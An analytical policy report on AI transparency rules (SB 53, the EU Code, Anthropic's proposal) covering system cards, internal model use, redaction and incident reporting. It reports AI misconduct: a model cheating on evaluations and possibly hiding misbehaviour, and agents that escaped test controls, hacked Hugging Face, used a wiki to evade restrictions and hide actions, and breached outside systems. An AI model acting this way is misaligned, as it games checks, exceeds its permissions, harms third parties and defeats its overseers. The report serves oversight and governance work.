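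|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | over | under | under |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | over | over | under |
| As success | over 270 hours (no interval given) | over | over | over |

METR would have misled readers by publishing only the 11.3 hours or only the highest figure, although both are correct under their scoring rules. The 11.3 hours alone would have reassured the readers with limits of 40 and 160 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, that figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest figure alone would have alarmed all three readers, because it suggests the model can do nearly seven weeks of work.

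With all three estimates and the rules behind them, each reader can reach a better conclusion. For the reader with the 8-hour limit, the scoring hardly matters because every estimate is over the limit, although the lowest interval extends down to 5 hours. The reader with the 40-hour limit has to consider what the limit is for. A success achieved by cheating is weak evidence that a model can automate AI research, because the model has not shown that it can do the work, but the cheating is itself evidence of danger if the worry is that the model will get around its developer's controls. The model exceeds the 160-hour limit only if every cheat counts as a success, but the reader with that limit should want more evidence before feeling reassured, because the interval for the middle estimate extends far beyond 160 hours.

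METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. Because METR explained its reasoning, readers can see that the conclusion does not depend on the disputed measurement.

METR also found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. METR said it might become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. A reader who saw only a falling rate of cheating would probably draw the opposite conclusion. METR's post would have been even more useful if it had included the number of cheating attempts at each task length, so that readers could apply their own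 scoring rules.

### What California and the EU require at release

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took to follow their safety framework. They can publish this in a system card. The law does not require human baselines, elicitation methods or margins of error, so a developer could arguably comply with a few sentences concluding that the model is below its risk threshold.

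The EU Code of Practice requires a much more detailed model report than the one California requires developers to publish. The developer must explain why the risk is acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that others can interpret the scores. But like the framework, the report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

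In June 2026, the developer Anthropic (2026) proposed a third approach in its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Developers would publish system cards at certain releases and a risk report at least every six months.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's proposal |
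|---|---|---|---|
| When a report is due | Every new or substantially modified frontier model | When a covered model goes on the EU market | General release of a model with materially greater capability or materially weaker safeguards |
| Tests | Summary of assessments and results | Detailed results with sample inputs and outputs | Summary of methods and results |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Not required | Justification with safety margins | Not required, but the risk report must assess residual risk |
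| What would change the conclusion | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Regular updates | No public update | At least every six months for the most capable models | Public risk report at least every six months |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office | The public |

Anthropic's rule would require fewer system cards than California's. A developer would have to publish one only if a new model was materially more capable than all its previous models in one of the four areas, or had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. This would spare developers and readers a long document about a minor update. However, Anthropic does not define "materially", and a developer that improved its models in small steps might never have to publish a card, even if the steps added up to a large change. The risk report would address this because it must discuss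 material changes since the previous report, but readers might learn about the change up to six months late, and a developer can release several models in a single summer.

The proposal's most useful idea is a test for the public version of a risk report. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with access to everything the developer knows. People with different thresholds can all use this test because it concerns the level of risk, not whether that level is acceptable. It is also stricter than a list of topics, since a developer could cover every topic and still leave out a worrying result.

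The drawback of this test is that it depends on outside review, because only someone with full access can tell whether a report passes. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, suggests how demanding the test could be. The report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, although METR had also seen material that was not public. METR objected mainly to the reasoning, which does not mean the risk was high. But readers who cannot reach the developer's conclusion from the published evidence have to take it on trust, which the test is meant to prevent.

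### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published a system card for it. Its own proposal might not have required it to publish one, because Anthropic judged the model to be at or slightly above the level of its earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research and similar to it in biology. Journalists and legislators are likely to read little beyond the card's executive summary, so the summary is a fair place to look for the items above. The table covers the summary's passages on weapons, AI research, misalignment and cyberattacks, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

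| Item | What the summary supplies | What the summary omits |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones | Who the attackers are and what resources they have |
| Test and baseline | Compares the model with Mythos 5.1 and, for AI research, with Anthropic's own staff | Names of the tests and scores of human experts |
| Elicitation | Nothing on these risks | Number of attempts, tools, and whether safeguards were on |
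| Results and uncertainty | Phrases such as "differed only modestly" | Scores and margins of error |
| Safeguards | Same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, and no evidence of a critical-severity way around the cyber safeguards | How long testers tried and how often they succeeded |
| Residual risk | "Low" for misalignment | A rating for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research |
| What would change the conclusion | For AI research, points to a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI | For novel weapons, mentions disqualifying weaknesses without naming them |

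Anthropic's full system cards give more detail than a summary can. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, devotes about 30 pages to the main catastrophic risks. It has separate sections on biology tests run by people and by software, on external testing, and on how far readers can rely on the alignment results. The card's own summary also discloses that, in a test of whether the model could run a covert influence campaign, a version without the usual safety training scored in a range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones and used simulated targets instead of people. The card gives readers enough information to dispute that interpretation.

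The Opus 5.5 summary relies heavily on comparison with earlier models. This is efficient, but any weakness in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one. Anthropic wrote that it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons "with some uncertainty". The Opus 5.5 summary bases the same judgement on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1, without repeating the caveat. Similarly, that July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supported its view of alignment risk by noting that Anthropic had rated Fable 5 as very low risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

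Some of the uncertainty is outside the developer's control. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs that Claude Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. On tests of how well models work on their own, models now score too close to the maximum for the results to mean much. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained in July that Anthropic was "going on vibes" as a result. Anthropic's measure of how much AI speeds up its own research is a reasonable replacement, but outsiders cannot run it. Anthropic did bring in outside evaluators before the release, including METR and the firm Frontier Design, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

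Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) fills some of the gaps. It breaks the case on misalignment into numbered claims that critics can challenge one at a time, and it lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. It also lists changes since the February report to the company's thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Because of these changes, "below our threshold" meant something slightly different in September than in February, which someone who read only the September summary would not have known.

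Anthropic could fix much of this by adding one page to the front of each card. For each risk, the page would list the most important test, the model's score with its margin of error, human experts' score, the test conditions, the residual risk, and the result that would have changed the conclusion. It would also list any threshold that had changed since the last card. Where no good test exists, Anthropic could state that on the page, so readers would know that the rating rests on judgement.

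## Internal models and information that cannot all be public

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, but its staff may have been using the model for weeks or months by then. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave it only to selected cybersecurity partners. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also cites GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before release. California's transparency report does not cover this period of internal use, because it is due when a developer makes a model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count.

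A model can cause harm before it is released. Developers use their newest models to write and review code and run experiments, sometimes with access to the systems that train the next model. A model that misbehaved could sabotage that training or copy its own weights out of the company. Some employees also use versions without the usual safety filters, which they could misuse or steal. Delaney and colleagues, who wrote their guide for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that the gap between internal and public models could grow. A company whose model speeds up AI research may not want its competitors to have it.

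Something similar to the first danger happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so a report tied to a product launch would not have covered what they were doing. CNA adds that no general federal law requires developers to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing.

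Tying reports to releases can also make the reports worse. Companies are often in a hurry to launch, so there is pressure to finish any required report on time, whatever its quality. This is partly because a delayed launch costs money every day, while a thin safety assessment may cost the company nothing for months. Staff may also come to think of the launch as the moment when the danger begins. Still, a release date has the big advantage that everyone can see it and knows a report is due.

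### When a report should be due

A law could instead require a report when internal use begins. That would cover the whole period, but it would move the rush to an earlier date. That date is also hard to determine, because companies keep retraining and adjusting their internal models, and many versions last only a short time. If governments had agreed on capability thresholds, they could require a report whenever a model crossed one. Without agreed thresholds, each developer would report against its own, which may be so far apart that a model improves a great deal without crossing any.

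Delaney and colleagues avoid the need for an agreed threshold by comparing each internal model with the models the same company has released. A model needs attention if it is riskier than all of them, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The company then checks whether the new model undermines its existing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If the safety case no longer holds, the company sends the regulator an update within 14 days. Even if nothing important has changed, it reports every three months, in case small changes have added up to a large one.

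The 14-day rule would have required a report on Mythos Preview by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. If reports were due only at the end of each quarter, the deadline would have been 31 March, one week before the announcement. If internal use had started on 1 April, the quarterly report would not have been due until 30 June.

The comparison has a weakness, because a company that has already released a risky model could use a similar one internally without a new safety case. A model that the public already uses can also become more dangerous inside the company, where it may have access to training systems. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) therefore propose reports on every model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether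 or not the public can use it. This is the better scope, because the damage a model can do depends on its access as well as its ability. They would require a report after any significant change in use or every 90 days, whichever comes first, but acknowledge that "significant" still needs a definition and that frequent reports could become rushed.

Until someone supplies that definition, the fixed date is the only part of either proposal that an outsider can easily enforce. It works as long as models improve little enough between reports that evidence about the last model still applies to the next. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by about 68% in a quarter, and a safeguard designed with a 25% margin would be out of date in less than six weeks. Faster progress would require wider margins or more frequent reports.

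### What to disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers to answer, in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, where they are much stronger, how they score on a few public tests of programming and AI research, and what share of internal computing they use. Outsiders could then notice a jump in ability before release and estimate how quickly the company is automating its research. However, competitors might learn of a new training run or a change in strategy and speed up their own work. To limit this, the company could tell regulators and auditors first, tell the public after a short delay, and publish only summaries of its computing figures. Repeating long tests is also expensive, so the company would run them only after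 major updates or every 90 days.

The usage questions cover the tasks models do and how closely people supervise them. Developers would say how long models usually work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The answers would help outsiders judge how much damage an incident could do, since an error in training data can carry over into the next model. Companies may worry about revealing how they work or how little they supervise their models. Charnock and colleagues would limit the public version to broad descriptions, such as "coding assistance", and give trusted outsiders the details. They accept that a regulator might still dislike what it reads, but finding such problems early is a major reason for sharing the information.

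For safety mitigations, a developer would describe its safeguards, how it tried to defeat them, and its models' scores on tests of misalignment and of whether people can follow their reasoning. Outsiders can use this information to improve the safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves and are mostly safe to describe, from the systems that catch violations. Developers would give the public an outline of those systems and share the details with trusted outsiders over secure channels.

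The governance questions cover which uses the company forbids, what rules and reporting channels its staff have, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how often it reviews its practices, and roughly how many people have access. The answers show whether the company has planned for problems. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before wide internal use, so readers can debate whether that was long enough. The harm from disclosure is mostly to the company's reputation. A company that has to publish its weaknesses may stop looking for them, and may also use a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest combining a public overview with confidential outside reviews, which should make companies less afraid of scrutiny.

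Answering all 15 questions would take work, so Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones in ability, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training pipeline human experts review. The last is the most informative because the share reviewed can fall without anyone deciding to lower standards. Suppose a team can properly review 500 changes a week. It can review 83% of the changes if models help produce 600, but only 10% if they help produce 5,000. A company that still reported reviewing 100% of 5,000 changes would probably be reviewing each one much less carefully, so it also needs to describe its review method.

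### From a list of facts to an argument

A developer could answer every question and still leave readers unsure whether its internal use of models is safe. Delaney and colleagues want the developer to argue that this use is safe, in a document called a safety case. They organise the evidence around two sources of danger and use the categories of means, motive and opportunity.

| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
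|---|---|---|---|
| A model acts on its own | Skill at research, hacking and hiding its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems unobserved, and past misbehaviour | What it can access, and how often monitors catch test attempts |
| An employee misuses or steals a model | How much more the model helps than public ones do | Background checks and records of security violations | Who has access, and how well controls hold up in tests |

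A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means to do harm, but that argument stops holding as models improve. It can also argue that the model lacks the opportunity, but only while its access controls and monitors work, so it has to keep testing them. Delaney and colleagues recommend evidence on means, opportunity and motive, so that the safety case still holds if one part fails. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because some models behave well only when they think they are being tested.

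Under their guide, companies should also present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and report odd behaviour even when it is far from proof of misalignment. If a company leaves out a kind of evidence, it should explain why. METR did this in its assessment of GPT-5, stating that the model's limited abilities made some tests for sabotage unnecessary.

The safety standard that Delaney and colleagues propose is more debatable. It would require a company to show that its internal use adds little risk compared with AI systems that are already public. Like the moving baselines described earlier, this standard would allow internal models to become more dangerous as public ones do.

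### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. This is an advance because a state government will hear about models that nobody outside the company can use.

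The requirement is weak, though. The law does not list what a summary must contain, so a few reassuring paragraphs might be enough. On a narrow reading of "any assessment", a company that assessed nothing that quarter would not have to send anything. But a company that promised quarterly assessments in its safety framework would break the law by skipping one. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements, so on a plain reading it also covers the summaries.

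New York's law will require similar summaries from 1 January 2027. State guidance sets quarterly deadlines for them, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's Code of Practice requires more detail, including a description in model reports of how a developer uses a model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to a model that never reaches the market, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume such models are exempt.

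Delaney and colleagues designed their guide so that one report could satisfy all three sets of rules, but no company has to follow it. At the federal level, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October 2026 that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Before and during training

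Some information is useful even before a model exists. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what they could share before a large training run:

- when training will start and end
- how much computing power it will use
- what kind of data it will use, such as whether the data includes biological sequences
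- how capable and risky the company expects the model to be
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are and who owns them
- how the company protects them
- who will test the model, and how much time they will have

Advance notice would let a government institute have testers ready when training ends. It could also make the company more careful, because outsiders could later check whether the promised testers got the promised time.

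A regulator can check several of these items against each other. Suppose a company reports a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would take about 3 × 10^26 operations, over the American coverage thresholds. If the company had declared 5 × 10^25, the regulator would have a reason to question that figure. A company could still falsify all the figures consistently, but that is harder than falsifying one.

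Companies will object that competitors could use dates and computing power to work out when to expect a product and what it cost. Belfield would weigh this against the public benefit for each item. The government-only reporting that Kolt and colleagues propose seems right for exact dates and amounts, since every competitor could use them but few members of the public could. The public could still learn that a company expects its next model to cross one of its capability thresholds, which would give hospitals or software companies time to prepare. The location of a data centre is harder to keep secret, because its power supply is often visible in satellite images.

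Plans made before training can also be wrong, because models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted. A company should update its expectations during a long training run if early tests contradict them. At Seoul, companies agreed to continue developing a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below their thresholds. Outsiders cannot assess whether companies are keeping that promise if they hear only the original forecast.

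### One figure and four readers

Who should see a piece of information depends on who could use it to reduce risk, who could use it to cause harm, and who can keep it secret. Kolt and colleagues would require government recipients to have good information security, technical skill, independence and the authority to act. They suggest that a company might send information about dangerous biological capabilities to some government agencies and not others.

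The share of internal computing that goes to unreleased models, for example, could be a useful warning but also a valuable secret. Charnock and colleagues ask for a similar figure, the share of internal inference (running models, as opposed to training them) that goes to models doing privileged work. Suppose a company's share for unreleased models rises from 20% to 60% in three months. This may mean that a new model has become good enough to take over much of the company's research.

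| Reader | What it receives | How it could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Monthly shares, total computing, the main tasks and the method of measurement, without delay | Ask what changed and whether safeguards kept up |
| Independent evaluator | The same, with usage records to check it against | Publish a view on whether the public version is fair |
| The public | Whether the share is under a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or over a half, three months late | Notice a large shift and press for an explanation |
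| Other developers | Only the public version | Little that would make their own models safer |

The regulator needs the method because the choice of unit can change the reported share. Suppose the unreleased model produces 30 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in a month and released models produce 70 billion, but the unreleased model needs five times as much computing per token. Its share is 30% if the company counts tokens and 68% if it counts computing. The regulator also needs the total, because a company that doubled its internal use of every model would report the same share even though twice as much work was going through unreleased models.

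Competitors can see anything that is made public. Charnock and colleagues worry that revealing a sudden shift towards internal research could make rivals race to catch up, so the public version is delayed and approximate. Averaging across companies would not hide much because there are so few of them. If a government published an average of 50% for three developers, one that knew its own share was 40% could work out that the other two averaged 55%.

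Companies already volunteer some commercially sensitive information. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, from which competitors can infer that its research may be speeding up. This weakens the argument that publishing a late and approximate share of computing would do serious commercial damage, though a regulator might still decide that it is too risky.

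A developer that discovers a new way around a common safeguard should tell other developers first, and the public only after the problem is fixed. Developers should usually publish overall test results and the level of residual risk, since these help attackers little.

### Rules for withholding information

California's main grounds for redaction (trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security) are legitimate. Publishing a list of a monitor's blind spots, for instance, would make the model less secure. But information that is dangerous to publish can also be embarrassing, and a company could cite the danger when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment.

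Trade secrecy is the ground for redaction most open to abuse, because almost any internal fact could interest a competitor. California requires only that a redaction be necessary to protect the secret, so a company could redact a trade secret even if the public had a strong reason to know it. The Seoul commitments are stricter and allow a company to withhold commercial information only if the harm from publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society.

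The description that California requires for each redaction is useful only if it is specific. Here are two invented versions of the same sentence:

> The monitor missed [redacted] of test attempts at sabotage.

> The monitor missed 6% of test attempts at sabotage. [Withheld for model security: the rate for each type of attempt, which could show an attacker which type to choose.]

The second version protects everything that an attacker could use and still gives the reader the most important number.

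A marked redaction tells readers that something is missing. A company can avoid revealing even that by leaving unwelcome information out of its report from the start, and California's redaction rules do not cover such omissions. Delaney and colleagues propose requiring companies to explain any kind of evidence they leave out, which would help address this problem. Without that requirement, strict redaction rules could encourage companies to write vaguer reports, which need fewer redactions.

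Someone other than the developer should also judge whether the redactions were justified. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the full text but does not provide for routine review of it. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed that an independent evaluator read the complete risk report and publish a review, including a view on "the appropriateness and materiality of any redactions". The evaluator could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be mostly free to criticise the company. It could write, for example, that a withheld passage would raise most readers' estimate of the risk. Readers would then know not to rely on the public version, even without seeing the passage.

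Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving model might read a published report about the safeguards meant to control it, a concern that other industries do not have. They recommend that companies consider this when deciding what to redact. They would also put all details on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because a description of how a company screens and monitors its staff could help a dishonest employee.

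### Reports the public cannot request

The public learns nothing directly from the quarterly summaries about what unreleased models can do. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need the information, and the law exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use that act to obtain them. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents each year, but the law does not require it to publish anything about the summaries. It is fair to object that the transparency law has left the public no better informed about unreleased models.

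Confidential reports can still protect people who never read them. A company will probably tell a regulator more if its competitors cannot see the answer, and it has to assess its internal use before it can summarise the results. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2005 finding that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit. If an accident happens later, the summaries will show what the company knew and when, which could help the state's attorney general prove that the company made a false statement.

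This reply depends on how well the office that receives the summaries can assess them. If nobody there can tell a good safety case from a bad one, companies will soon learn that a vague summary is enough. The office also cannot order a company to stop using a model, so a warning may have to reach someone who can. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the quarterly summaries. The omission may be an oversight, but it weakens the earlier case for disclosure, which assumes that the evidence will reach the people who decide whether to impose restrictions.

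California could fix much of this without publishing any company's secrets. It could add the summaries to the list of documents that officials may pass on, and report each year how many summaries it received, how many raised a new concern and how many it sent back for more detail. It could also publish each summary, with justified redactions, a year after the company submitted it. Most of the commercial secrets would be out of date by then, and companies would know that the public could eventually compare their reassurances with what happened.

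## Reporting incidents whose seriousness is unclear

Quarterly summaries and system cards come out on a schedule, but an incident report is due only when something goes wrong. The law therefore has to set a threshold for how serious an incident must be before it requires a report. Legislators who let developers choose the thresholds for their models had to write this one themselves.

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the text, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

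1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

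Every item on this list except deception requires harm to have already happened. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that can break into hardened computer systems, the theft would not be a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt.

Only the deception clause covers a warning sign without actual harm, and it depends on the unsettled question of how much risk is too much. The developer is the first to decide whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased", so a developer that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will report less than a more worried one that has seen the same behaviour.

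### Deadlines

A California developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. By statute, the state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not have to cover how the developer found the problem, who was affected, or what the developer has changed since. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to.

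Illinois uses similar categories but gives developers 72 hours to report. According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, the 72 hours start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This is a better starting point than California's "discovering", which a company could argue happens only at the end of its investigation. Illinois Senate Democrats say that reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and that the deadline falls to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she also announced a deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

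The EU's Code of Practice sets different reporting deadlines for different types of harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two of them: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and the reports go to the AI Office and national authorities.

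A short deadline gets a warning to officials while they can still act on it, but a developer may not know much three days into an investigation. Illinois and New York will probably receive first reports with little detail, which is acceptable if officials ask for more later.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-known test of these definitions was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, says the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to California's complaint, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed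 the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

An earlier episode took much longer to become public. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents shared ways to complete tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

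Two outside researchers found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They and their colleagues published a report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, says that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI denied a separate claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

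OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to the complaint. The websites included a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the access only in September.

Other companies besides OpenAI also disclosed incidents late. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

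| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May 2026 | 5 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's models access Australian government sites | June 2026 | September 2026, to the government |
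| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |

OpenAI was quickest to report the Hugging Face incident, which the victim had already made public. It also acknowledged the wiki episode within a day of the researchers' report, after weeks of silence. Five incidents are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit the earlier argument about why companies benefit from silence, since a company gains little by staying quiet once outsiders know.

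Each delay in the table combines the time the developer took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell anyone. For example, the model uploaded the file in October 2025, OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and OpenAI published the case 114 days later. Legal deadlines cover only the time after discovery, so a developer that monitors its models badly can take seven months to notice an incident and still report it on time.

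### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

No court has decided whether the attack was a critical safety incident under California's law. The table is an analysis based on the statute's wording and the public accounts of the attack.

| Part of the definition | What is met | What is missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of weights, causing injury | Nothing clearly | No reported death or injury |
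| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | An unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the types of conduct the law lists | No sign of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control causing injury | Loss of control | No reported death or injury |
| Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | The agents got past controls and tried to hide their actions | Whether the deception was aimed at OpenAI, whether the test exception applies, and whether the risk "materially increased" |

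The state has a serious argument only under the deception clause. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says that OpenAI's agent tried to hide its actions as part of the breach. A company lawyer could answer that breaking out of a test environment through a software flaw is not deception, and that hiding from Hugging Face is different from deceiving OpenAI.

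The exception for evaluations offers less protection than it appears to. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test to elicit hacking, not to find out whether its agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. In the statute, "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, in which case the exception would not apply.

The remaining criterion is catastrophic risk. The clause depends on what the behaviour demonstrates about future risk, and hundreds of agents attacked a real company with nobody directing them, so a cautious developer should have reported the attack. A developer that did not report it would still have a respectable defence, because the reported damage was far below $1 billion and a company could reasonably say that the attack showed a badly built test environment. That is a poor result for the most serious known incident of the year.

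Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over its testing practices, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. He also called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. International Business Times UK describes his two claims as unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case may not settle what counts as a critical safety incident.

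The wiki episode fits the definition even less well, although the deception was more obvious. The agents discussed how to avoid detection and get around their developer's restrictions, which is close to the first half of the deception clause. But it is hard to argue that posts on a disused wiki demonstrate a greater risk of mass death. The Next Web points out that the episode also does not fit neatly into the EU's categories, since there was no clear security breach and no measurable harm.

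### Why OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in system cards and papers. Because Hugging Face had suffered a security breach, OpenAI followed the usual practice for security incidents and disclosed it quickly. It considered the wiki episode "similar to the ones we'd shared" and did not announce it separately.

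The distinction is real, and a company cannot announce every odd thing a model does, but an incident's similarity to an earlier one is a bad reason not to report it. A single case of agents misusing the internet may be a fluke. If they do it again thousands of times on another site, reporting this lets readers know that the first case was not a fluke and that any fix did not work. When a company reports only new types of incident, readers cannot tell how often the old types recur.

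People also disagree about which incidents belong in the security category. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the agents' activity on the wiki as a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed this. When the developer chooses the category, it also decides how quickly the public hears about the incident.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI accepted that its practice had to change. On 16 September 2026 it published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six case reports. Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible case and ask for the company to make it public. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still do not know and whether anyone outside the company was affected. They put the case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*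 describes:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | Twelve business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review | None |

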